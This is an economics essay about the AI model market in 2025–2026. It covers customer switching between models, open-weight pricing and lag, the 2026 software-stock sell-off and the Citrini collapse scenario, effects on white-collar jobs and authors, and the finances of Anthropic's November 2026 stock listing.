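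Individual customers moved much less. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and two of the four economists worked for Microsoft. Over half of Azure's business customers used only one model in a given month. Most of those that used several still did more than 90 percent of their work with one, which suggests they were mainly trying out the others.

New models mostly replaced older ones from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models hardly changed. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, total use rose and no rival's use visibly fell. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop on this research, lists as its first conclusion that demand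 for new models rarely comes from rival developers' customers.

This is evidence that competition among AI companies is not mainly business stealing. When the market is growing quickly, a company can take the lead by attracting most of the new use while its rivals keep their customers. But the comparisons cover only the 20 days on either side of a release, so they would miss customers who left slowly. OpenRouter also attracts young technology companies, and nearly half of its recent use was for programming, so other buyers may behave differently.

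Many customers don't need the best model. Companies that used AI to write for search engines paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens sent, while those that used it for translation paid 17 cents. In December 2025, nine tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter went through models that scored about 0.6 or less on the ability index, while the best scored over 0.7.

### Why open-weight models earn so little

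Between May and September 2025, open-weight models handled about 21 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter but brought in only 4 percent of the revenue. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open-weight models cost about a sixth as much per token as closed models, which accounts for their small share of revenue.

The prices are low because anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model. Customers could buy GPT-5 only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, but 16 companies offered DeepSeek's V3 and competed on price, which pushes the price toward the cost of computing. The developer may earn nothing when other companies host its model, so even the 4 percent overstates what the makers of open-weight models received.

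It is harder to explain why such low prices don't attract more customers. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. For each week from June to August 2025, Nagle and Yue identified cases where an open-weight model was both cheaper and better on a benchmark than a closed one, and calculated what customers would have saved by switching. Switching would have cut the average price by about 70 percent and raised scores by 14 percent. Applying the savings to the whole market for access to AI models, which they put at $35.1 billion in 2025, gives a total of $24.8 billion.

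Much of that would have been a transfer. Suppose OpenAI charges $2.00 to process a million tokens, which costs it $0.50. If the customer switches to a host that charges $0.18 and just covers its costs, the customer saves $1.82, OpenAI loses $1.50, and society gains $0.32. So the $24.8 billion mainly measures how much closed models' makers earn from customers who, judged by the benchmarks, could do better elsewhere. The total is also a rough extrapolation, because OpenRouter handles only about 1 percent of the market. And some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model instead.

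Some customers may have had good reasons to stay. Benchmarks may not measure reliability or style, a large American company is easier to hold responsible when something goes wrong, and rewriting software for another model costs money. Other customers may not have known about cheaper models, or may have wrongly believed that an open-weight model would expose their data. Only the customers who stayed by mistake missed out on savings, and Nagle and Yue could not tell how many fell into each group.

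*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how a developer can encourage customers to stay. A business that builds a product on one model learns that model's weaknesses and how to work around them, and loses some of this knowledge if it switches. The developer may therefore charge little at first so that customers build up experience, then earn the money back later. If a government requires the developer to publish everything, switching may become so easy that the developer stops trying to keep its customers and raises its price immediately. Customers could then end up worse off, though this danger can disappear if their experience carries over to other models.

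### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed models by how long ago the closed models reached the same scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

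Other measures show a somewhat larger gap. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026; an earlier Epoch AI average was three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months on long tasks, though Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open software. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Earlier that year AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had put that lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released in 2025.

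*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests whose questions were public and by eight to ten months on private ones. Training data can include public questions but not private ones, so part of the apparent catching up may come from training on the test questions.

Open-weight models are also no longer always cheap. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison (2026). Moonshot had promised to release the weights but had not yet done so, so no other company could host the model for less.

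Whether a closed model makes a profit can depend on how many months pass before an open-weight model matches it. Suppose a company spends $2.5 billion to train a model that it will replace after a year. The model earns $400 million a month above its running costs until an open-weight model matches it, and $100 million a month after that. With a three-month lead, the model earns $2.1 billion and the company loses $400 million. With a six-month lead, the model earns $3 billion and the company makes a $500 million profit. Users gain more from the shorter lead because they get the low price three months sooner, but a company that expects so short a lead may not train the next model.

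### What chatbot users gain

All these prices are for businesses that buy access to models. The best-known estimate of the gain to people who use chatbots themselves comes from the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, whose work Nagle and Yue cite. In the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025, they estimated that chatbots such as ChatGPT gave Americans $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024, based on a survey like the one used earlier to value Facebook and search engines. If 80 million people used the tools, that would be about $100 a month each.

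OpenAI, the largest seller of chatbots, had about $3.7 billion in revenue worldwide that year. By July 2025 that had risen to an annual rate of $12 billion, including sales to businesses. Even if all $12 billion had come from American chatbot users and OpenAI had no costs, it would have received only 11 percent of the combined value. That share is small, like the one Nordhaus found for innovators, although he counted only extra profit and OpenAI was making a loss.

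The $97 billion estimate is less reliable than the revenue figures. It depends on the average survey answer, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. As with search engines, some of the value may come only from keeping up with other users. The survey also doesn't count harm to others, such as employers who can no longer judge applicants by their cover letters.

Investors paid for some of what users gained. If it costs $5 a month to serve someone who pays nothing and values the service at $30, the user's surplus is $30 but society gains only $25. The other $5 is a transfer from shareholders, like the discounts at Pets.com. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out what businesses gain from AI and what their customers then save.

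People and companies have since begun to spend much more on generative AI. The analyst Azeem Azhar, interviewed in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, estimated that they spent $110 billion on it outside China in the year to June 2026. Nvidia's customers would need about that much every year for five years to recover one year's spending on its data center equipment.

### Will a few companies dominate?

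Training costs favor companies with many users. If two companies each spend $5 billion on a model, the one with 100 million users has to recover $50 from each user, while the one with 10 million has to recover $500. The number of companies selling closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number making open-weight models grew to 75. New companies were still entering the market, but not by competing with the most expensive closed models.

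Large companies also have better access to computing. Tunguz cites Amazon's chief executive, who expected the company to spend $220 billion in 2026 and still not meet demand. A company that has reserved chips can serve customers whom a rival has to turn away. Companies with many users can also have an advantage in data, because the way people use a model helps its developer improve it.

AI that speeds up AI research could matter most to whether leading companies stay ahead. Suppose one company is three months ahead, and its models let it do research 50 percent faster than its followers. After a year it would be nine months ahead. Followers might keep up by buying access to the leader's models for their own research, unless the leader kept its best ones to itself. The lag Epoch AI measured rose only from three months to four, so no leader was visibly pulling away like this yet in 2026.

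Rivals can also learn from one another easily. They can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, and anyone can build on open weights. Some of the best-funded companies may be less willing to share their weights in future. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but Xu and colleagues point out that in April 2026 it withheld the weights of its new model, Muse Spark.

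Companies in a market with few competitors don't necessarily make high profits. If three companies sell interchangeable models, each can win customers from the others by charging slightly less, and prices may fall until they barely cover the cost of training. *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish research institute Funcas, expects the market to resemble cloud computing, in which several companies can succeed but only with enormous investment. It argues that as models become more alike, computing capacity, distribution and access to money will matter more than a small lead in ability. Companies that own data centers earn money regardless of which company's model sells best.

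### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?*, published in December, Gahntz (2026) bases four scenarios on how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of competing | Who does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers of applications and companies that reach customers |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of computing infrastructure, and some makers of applications |
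| Specialized Frontiers | For general uses, but not in special fields | Low | Companies with their own data in a particular field |
| Big AI | No | High | The leading AI companies and the largest technology firms |

The names of the first two scenarios compare AI to medicines whose patents have run out and to crude oil, which is much the same whoever sells it but expensive to extract. According to Gahntz, only the Big AI scenario supports the valuations of the leading AI companies, because it is the only one in which a few of them can charge well above their costs. Before Anthropic went public, Axios similarly described the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic as dependent on the best AI staying scarce.

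The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't clearly fit one scenario. Open-weight models lagged closed ones only briefly, and the price of a given ability collapsed, which both point toward interchangeable models. But customers kept paying several times more for closed models that scored no better on benchmarks, which points toward Big AI. Much of the evidence on what customers paid comes from 2025, when the best open-weight models were newer and fewer businesses had tried them. Gahntz does not say how likely each scenario is.

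Gahntz also concludes that chip makers and computing providers win in every scenario, but that is doubtful for their shareholders. Every internet company needed fiber-optic cable, yet a glut of it bankrupted many of the companies that owned it. Chip makers' profits would also shrink if chip production caught up with demand.

None of the four scenarios necessarily creates the most total wealth. In Generic AI, users would get most of the gain, while the shares of today's AI companies would lose much of their value. In Big AI, owners would keep more of the gain and high prices would keep some people from using AI, but the profits could pay for better models. Gahntz recommends measures that would help in most scenarios, such as making AI services work with one another and making it cheaper to switch cloud providers. These measures would let customers keep more of the gain, and would cost AI companies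 most where customers now stay only because leaving is difficult.

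## The fall in software shares in 2026 and who bears AI's losses

In early 2026, investors began to worry that AI might become good enough to replace software companies' products, and shares in those companies fell to about a third below their 2025 peak. The shares had made up the year's losses by October, but the fall had already started an argument about who loses when AI succeeds.

### The sell-off and the recovery

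Around the start of February, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. Some investors thought the plug-ins could replace programs that large businesses pay for, according to *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026). On February 3, the S&P 500's software and services index fell nearly 4 percent. The next day it fell for the sixth session in a row, bringing the losses to about $830 billion, according to *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (Reuters, 2026).

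By February 6, a broader index of North American software shares was down more than 20 percent for the year, while the S&P 500 was flat, S&P Global reported. J.P. Morgan soon put the total loss in software at about $2 trillion. Fortune (2026) quoted Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank as saying that as recently as October, investors had priced almost every technology company as a winner. Goldman Sachs analysts had warned of this mistake in 2025.

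Shares fell again on February 23, the day after Citrini Research, a small firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), an essay set in 2028 in which AI succeeds and the American economy collapses as a result. IBM's shares fell 13 percent that day, according to Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini's AI Scenario?* attributes $300 billion of losses to the essay, while Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) calls it a partial cause. Software shares recovered a little that week, when Anthropic became a partner of some of the companies it had seemed to threaten, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*.

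After a later bout of selling, the S&P 500's software and services index was down 25.5 percent for the year, according to *AI Disruption Jitters Return* (markettradersdaily, 2026). By early October, software shares were reaching new highs for 2026 because analysts had sharply raised their earnings forecasts, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that one software fund had risen 41 percent since April. That gain makes up for a fall of 29 percent, but a share that has fallen by a third needs a gain of 50 percent to recover, so some software companies' shares may still have been below their 2025 peaks.

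Trading methods probably made the swings larger. Carew and McGee (2026) reported in *Momentum, leveraged trading keep software stocks on roller coaster* that investors blamed borrowed money and strategies that buy whatever has been rising. Suppose a fund has $100 of its investors' money, borrows another $100 and holds $200 of software shares. If the shares fall 5 percent, the fund has $190 of shares and still owes $100, which leaves $90 of investors' money. To keep its holdings at twice that amount, it has to sell $10 of shares, which pushes the price down further.

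*The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) called the panic misguided and pointed to strong businesses such as Salesforce and IBM. The recovery supports that view but doesn't prove it. Suppose a company is worth $100 if AI leaves it alone and $25 if AI replaces its product. Investors who see a one in three chance of replacement will pay $75. If the price later rises to $95, investors' estimate of that chance has dropped to about 7 percent, but $75 may still have been a sensible price at the time.

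### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research called its essay a scenario, not a prediction. In it, the trouble starts in software, when customers find that AI coding agents can help them build their own versions of the programs they rent. One purchasing manager gets a 30 percent discount just by threatening to switch. Software companies also charge for each person who uses a program, so clients that dismiss 15 percent of their staff cancel 15 percent of their licenses. The software companies then dismiss staff too, and spend part of the savings on AI.

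Other employers of office workers do the same. The dismissed workers spend less, so companies sell less and replace more people with AI to protect their profits. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now drives for Uber for $45,000, while an AI agent does the old job for $200 a month. Workers who borrowed against high salaries struggle to pay their mortgages. Software companies default on loans funded partly by the savings of people who bought annuities from life insurers.

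In one scenario for June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak. Workers' share of national output has fallen from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent. Nvidia still reports record sales, and the founders and early investors of AI companies have become very rich.

The essay describes a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. The company saves $15 million, its AI suppliers sell $15 million more, and the staff lose $30 million in pay. If the suppliers spend $5 million to provide the extra computing, they and the company together gain $25 million. If the dismissed workers find no other work, society is $5 million poorer. If they earn a quarter of their old pay elsewhere, as the product manager does, they lose $22.5 million and society is $2.5 million richer. Even then, nine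 tenths of what the owners gain is a transfer from the workers.

### The replies

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, published a reply two days later. Employers were advertising 11 percent more jobs for software engineers than a year before, and the share of people using generative AI daily at work was stable. Citadel expected AI to spread as earlier technologies had, slowly at first because organizations take time to change. It also argued that replacing office workers quickly would push up the price of computing until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks.

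Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, added in April that the computing a task needs grows with the square of its complexity, so a task twice as complex needs four times the computing. Falling prices weaken this argument. If prices fall fiftyfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for a fixed level of ability, the same money buys tasks about seven times as complex a year later. Citadel's argument is stronger while chips are scarce.

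Citadel's main argument is that output can't keep rising while total spending collapses, because somebody has to buy whatever a country produces. When income moves from workers to owners, the owners spend it, invest it or pay tax on it, though they spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. In the scenario, income equal to 10 percent of national output moves from workers to owners. If workers would have spent 95 cents of each dollar and owners spend 50, consumer spending falls by 4.5 percent of output. Investment, government spending or exports must then rise by the same amount to prevent a recession.

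This rules out one part of the scenario, the "Ghost GDP" that appears in the national accounts without circulating through the economy. It doesn't rule out the recession Citrini Research also describes, in which output falls because the extra investment never comes. Citadel thought such a recession would require a persistent failure of governments to redistribute income and a shortage of things to invest in.

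Workers could also lose without a recession if owners' spending replaced theirs. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a precedent, the Engels pause, which the economist Robert Allen named after Friedrich Engels. During it, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person in Britain grew while wages stagnated. Allen thinks another such pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. Citadel's reply is therefore stronger against the predicted collapse than against the predicted transfer.

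In *The AI Disruption* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called the scenario possible but not quite plausible. He expects AI to shrink the workforce in some industries, such as software, and to give workers elsewhere better tools. Rules will protect some jobs. Merging companies, for instance, pay bankers for a formal opinion that the price is fair because it helps them defend against lawsuits, and a court may not accept one from an AI model.

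Damodaran argues that the speed at which AI replaces workers matters most. If it replaces many workers quickly, the gains and losses are both largest, and the losses may exceed the gains at first. If it replaces the same number slowly, those workers have time to retrain or retire. AI companies profit most from fast change across many industries, while the rest of the economy does better with slow change in a few.

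The Kent Clark Center, which polls economists, asked its finance panel whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services within five years would substantially reduce the market value of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61 percent of the answers were uncertain, 29 percent disagreed and 10 percent agreed. Panelist Anil Kashyap thought Citrini Research described large organizations reacting far faster than they plausibly could. Because the poll is about share prices, it doesn't show what the panel expected for workers.

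### Where the lost value could have gone

The service that costs $8 to provide and sells for $10 can show what investors might have feared. Suppose the old suppliers are software companies and the new method, which costs $4, is AI. A million units sell each year:

| What happens | Software firms | AI firms | Customers | New wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI firm takes the whole market at $9 | −$2 million | +$5 million | +$1 million | $4 million |
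| AI firms take the market and compete the price down to $5 | −$2 million | +$1 million | +$5 million | $4 million |
| Software firms keep their customers by cutting the price to $8.50 | −$1.5 million | $0 | +$1.5 million | $0 |
| Software firms buy the new method from an AI firm for $6 a unit and charge $9 | +$1 million | +$2 million | +$1 million | $4 million |

In the first row, software shareholders' $2 million passes to the AI firm, along with most of the new wealth. In the second, customers get the most. The third row shows the purchasing manager's discount. Nobody produces anything more cheaply, so the software firms' loss is a transfer to their customers. The scenario includes similar cases in other industries, such as insurance. Insurers earn 15 to 20 percent of their premiums from customers who renew without shopping around, and lose that income when AI agents do the shopping.

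Software shares would fall in any of the first three cases, so we can't tell from the sell-off alone where investors expected the money to go. The later evidence fits the last row better. Software companies became Anthropic's partners, and analysts raised their earnings forecasts. Anthropic then listed at $1.5 trillion in November, after software shares had recovered, so its value did not depend on theirs staying low. But forecasts cover only the next few years, and a software company can report growing profits for some time before its customers leave. In the 1970s, shareholders of the large computer firms lost heavily years before the firms that replaced them went public.

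### Workers that AI can help, and products it can replace

In 2022, investors had treated exposure to AI as good news. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) estimated how much of the work in each occupation generative AI could affect, then scored listed American companies by the kinds of workers they employed. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, shares in the more exposed companies earned about 0.4 percent a day more than those in the less exposed ones, which would add up to about 4 percent over ten trading days. The results varied widely, even within industries.

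Exposure to AI affects a company's costs and its prices. Damodaran warns that AI may not raise the profits of companies that buy it, because competitors can buy it too and customers may end up with the savings, as they did when rival banks all bought computers. If customers can use AI to do the work themselves, prices may fall below what the companies need to stay in business. Investors seem to have thought mainly about costs in 2022 and about prices in February 2026.

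The study measures investors' expectations, so it doesn't show that exposed companies became more productive. The higher share prices could partly reflect expected transfers from workers who would lose their jobs and not find others that paid as well.

### Gains that other people cannot buy

*Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2020) presents a model in which investors' gains on new firms don't fully make up for their losses on old ones, even if they own shares in every listed company. New projects compete with old ones and reduce the value of existing companies. Part of the profit from each new project goes to the people who had the idea. They can't sell a share of ideas they haven't had yet, so other people can't buy that part of the gain in advance. Most households live on wages and whatever they own of existing companies, so they can end up with a smaller share of the country's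 consumption even though the economy grows.

In the first row of the table, at a 10 percent return, the AI firm is worth $50 million and the old suppliers lose $20 million of value. Suppose the founders own the whole AI firm and sell half to the public for $25 million. That is what the shares are worth, so the public gains nothing from buying them, and its old shares have lost $20 million. The stock market's total value rises by $30 million, but everyone who owned shares before is poorer. In practice the public may gain something, because some innovations come from companies that are already listed and early buyers can pay less than the shares are worth.

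Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, takes the argument a step further in *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025). If people fear that AI will wipe out much of their income, they may pay extra for AI shares because those shares would rise just when they needed the money. Suppose a share will be worth $100 in normal times and $300 if AI displaces its owner, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. On average it will be worth $120. If a dollar is worth three times as much to the owner after displacement, the share is worth

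(0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × 3 × $300) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 3) = $150

The extra $30 is like an insurance premium. It makes AI companies more valuable without anyone expecting them to earn more, so high AI share prices could partly reflect fear. Nobody has measured how large this effect is, and the sharp fall in AI shares in November 2026 suggests that worries about financing and returns can easily outweigh it.

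The insurance could fail in several ways. If competition keeps pushing down the price of AI models, customers could receive most of the gain from displacement, leaving shareholders little. Governments could also tax AI computing to support displaced workers, as the US administration considers doing in the Citrini scenario. Few of the people who most need the insurance can afford much of it, since the bottom half of American households own about 1 percent of stocks.

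### White-collar jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, cited in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and lists AI as a possible cause.

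AI probably did not cause the whole gap, because white-collar employment started to fall only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies had reorganized any work around it. Many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made expansion more expensive. Damodaran notes that technology companies can blame AI for layoffs that correct their own earlier mistakes. For that reason, he called it a noisy signal when the payments company Block cited AI in announcing that it would dismiss almost 40 percent of its staff. The pre-pandemic trend might have slowed anyway.

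Citadel's figures on job advertisements don't show that AI is harmless, either. They date from February 2026 and cover one occupation, and an 11 percent rise in a year can follow a much larger fall. If companies mostly stop hiring instead of dismissing people, those looking for their first office job bear the losses, and they don't appear in layoff figures.

The loss depends on how much of the gap AI caused and how much less those people earn. If AI caused a third of it, and each of the 500,000 people affected found other work that paid $20,000 a year less, they would lose $10 billion a year. That is about a tenth of the $97 billion that Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated American chatbot users gained in 2024. If AI caused the whole gap and each of the 1.5 million people affected lost $80,000 a year, the loss would be $120 billion, more than the chatbot users' gain. Neither loss figure includes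 lower pay for people who kept their jobs, and the $97 billion excludes gains to businesses and their customers.

Comparing occupations would give better evidence. Higher interest rates and overhiring should affect a company's accountants and its event planners in much the same way, while AI should reduce hiring most in occupations where it can do more of the work.

### Authors and publishers

Authors and publishers complain instead that AI companies trained models on their work, usually without paying, and can now sell text that competes with it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, a thousandth of its value when it went public, to settle a lawsuit by authors. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

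The settlement covered Anthropic's piracy of books and didn't set a price for training on them. The judge had ruled that the training was lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Under that ruling, an AI company that buys one copy of each book and trains on it might owe the authors nothing more, though other courts may decide differently.

Training on a book doesn't use it up, so it can create new wealth without taking anything from the author. The author loses if readers or clients then use the model instead. If the newcomer in the $10 service example had learned the job from the old suppliers' translations, a license fee could compensate them for the $2 million a year they lose. But the fee goes to whoever owns the text, who may not be the person whose job disappears.

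*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 publicly known deals in which companies sold data for AI. Only 16 had a public price, and those totaled at least $677.3 million. News Corp, for example, agreed to sell access to its articles for roughly $250 million over five years. Only six deals shared revenue with the people who created the material, and the only known amount was $2,500. The online forum Reddit had sold $203 million of data licenses by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote its posts.

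These figures probably understate what creators received, because 57 deals had undisclosed prices and journalists employed by publishers can benefit through their wages. Even so, the money went mainly to companies that had collected other people's work. Reddit's users had agreed to terms that let the company reuse what they wrote, long before anyone knew what it would be worth for training AI.

Jia and colleagues argue that AI companies will eventually suffer too, because people who earn nothing from their work will produce less of it. Reddit's volunteers may keep writing, since they did so for years without expecting money. But a newspaper that loses readers to AI summaries has to cut reporters, and an AI model can't supply the facts they would have found.

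## Anthropic's stock market listing and what its price measures

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first company that mainly makes frontier AI models to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, gave the public a first look at its accounts. At the offer price of $83 a share, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. To justify that price, the company will probably have to earn about as much in ten years as Nvidia earns today. It could do so by creating wealth, taking it from others, or both.

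### How much money the listing raised

Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It ended up selling 980 million at $83, as Oreskovic reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). News reports gave totals from $79.4 billion to $119.5 billion for the money raised, because they counted different sales:

| Sales counted | Running total |
|---|---|
| 956 million shares sold by Anthropic itself | $79.4 billion |
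| Plus 24 million shares sold by existing shareholders | $81.3 billion |
| Plus non-voting shares sold privately to seven business partners | $107.3 billion |
| Plus extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy | $119.5 billion |

The split in the first two rows comes from *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), the third total from The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion* (2026), and the last from *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). SpaceX set the previous IPO record in June, when it raised $75 billion.

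Nearly all the money raised went to the company. Existing shareholders received only about $2 billion, so insiders turned very little of their wealth into cash that day. When a company sells new shares at a fair price, its value rises by the amount it receives, and nobody becomes richer or poorer. Part of the $1.5 trillion is therefore cash that investors had just paid in.

The shares opened at $111.50, rose as high as $114.99 and closed the first day at just over $97, according to CBS News and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. They fell more than 10 percent the next day. On November 24 they dropped below $83, as Moadel reported in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026). On December 3 they closed at $121.04, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026). The next morning they reached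 a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 in the first 17 minutes of trading, the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

Some of these movements transferred money between investors. A buyer who got shares at $83 and sold at the first day's close made $14 a share, or about $13.7 billion on 980 million shares. Economists call this "money left on the table" because the existing owners could have raised the same amount by giving up a smaller part of the company. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic reserved up to a fifth of the shares for individual investors, so some of that gain went to ordinary savers. Anyone who bought at the opening price and sold on November 24 lost more than a quarter of their money.

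Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, on December 21. Funds holding more than $800 billion track that index, and they will have to buy the shares regardless of what their managers think of the company. Their buying could raise the price even if no one's forecast of Anthropic's profits changes.

### Why the same price gives two valuations

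In its November 10 filing, Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares after the listing. That count excludes options, shares promised to staff and other securities that could become shares. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, traced the two valuations in the press to whether these potential shares are counted. The headline figure of $1.5 trillion includes them all, which implies a total of about 18.1 billion shares.

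| Share price | Existing shares only | Including possible future shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $121.04 (close on December 3) | $1.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The larger number is the better guide to the profits investors expect from the whole company. If a firm has 100 shares and owes its staff another 38, the staff will get more than a quarter of whatever is paid to shareholders. But the larger number is slightly too high, because people with options must pay for their shares. An option to buy an $83 share for $20 is worth about $63.

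Anthropic's last private valuation before the listing was $965 billion, set in May when investors put in $65 billion (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). The valuation had risen by $535 billion at the listing, and about $105 billion of that was new money from the public sale and the private placement. If both valuations count possible future shares, the other $430 billion came from investors raising their estimates of the existing company's value.

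### Revenue and adjusted profit

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The quarterly figures below come from the amended prospectus, as described in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
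|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It also spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which it said cost significantly more than capacity booked years ahead. The extra cost is a transfer to the companies that had spare computers, like the scarcity profit on chips.

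According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026, or 10 percent of revenue. Under ordinary accounting rules, it had an operating loss of $693 million in the same six months. The adjusted figure leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, among other things. Such pay uses no cash, but it is a cost to the other shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company.

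Anthropic's business quickly became more profitable. It brought in about 67 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on equipment because it rented most of its computers.

Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, gives three reasons: OpenAI gained customers, Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and some businesses moved to cheaper open-weight models. OpenAI's gain is business stealing, unless its models served those customers better. The move to open-weight models is the kind of price competition that passes gains to users. Anthropic also depends heavily on a few buyers, since its five largest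 customers provide a quarter of its revenue.

### The $80 billion loss

For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, five times its revenue. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose investors lend a company $100 and may exchange the loan for 10 shares, which are worth $10 each at the time. If the shares rise to $26, the investors can exchange the loan for shares worth $260. If the company records the loan at its current value, its debt has grown from $100 to $260, and it must report the $160 difference as a loss even though it has paid out no money. When the investors take their shares, the debt disappears from the books.

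The loss was large because Anthropic's value had risen so much. The lenders gain the $160 in the example at the expense of the other shareholders, because they get shares for less than the shares are now worth. This gain does not show whether customers pay more for the company's services than the services cost to provide.

Damodaran attributes $72 billion of the loss to the notes and calls the other $8 billion or so an operating loss. But Anthropic's own operating loss for the period was only $693 million, so most of that $8 billion must also have come from non-operating items. The net loss reached $104 billion over the first nine months, including about $23 billion in the third quarter, when the operating loss was again under $1 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the lenders have in effect already exchanged their notes for shares, so losses on this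 scale should stop.

Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion and Damodaran at $114 billion. By any of these estimates, Anthropic had used only a small part of its investors' money. With the proceeds of the listing, it should have around $240 billion.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

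Anthropic has signed contracts for far more computing than it uses now. Reports put the total anywhere from $441 billion to $901 billion, again because they counted different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $441 billion | The 70 percent of seven large contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
| $630 billion | All of those seven contracts |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's estimate of all computing commitments in the October prospectus |
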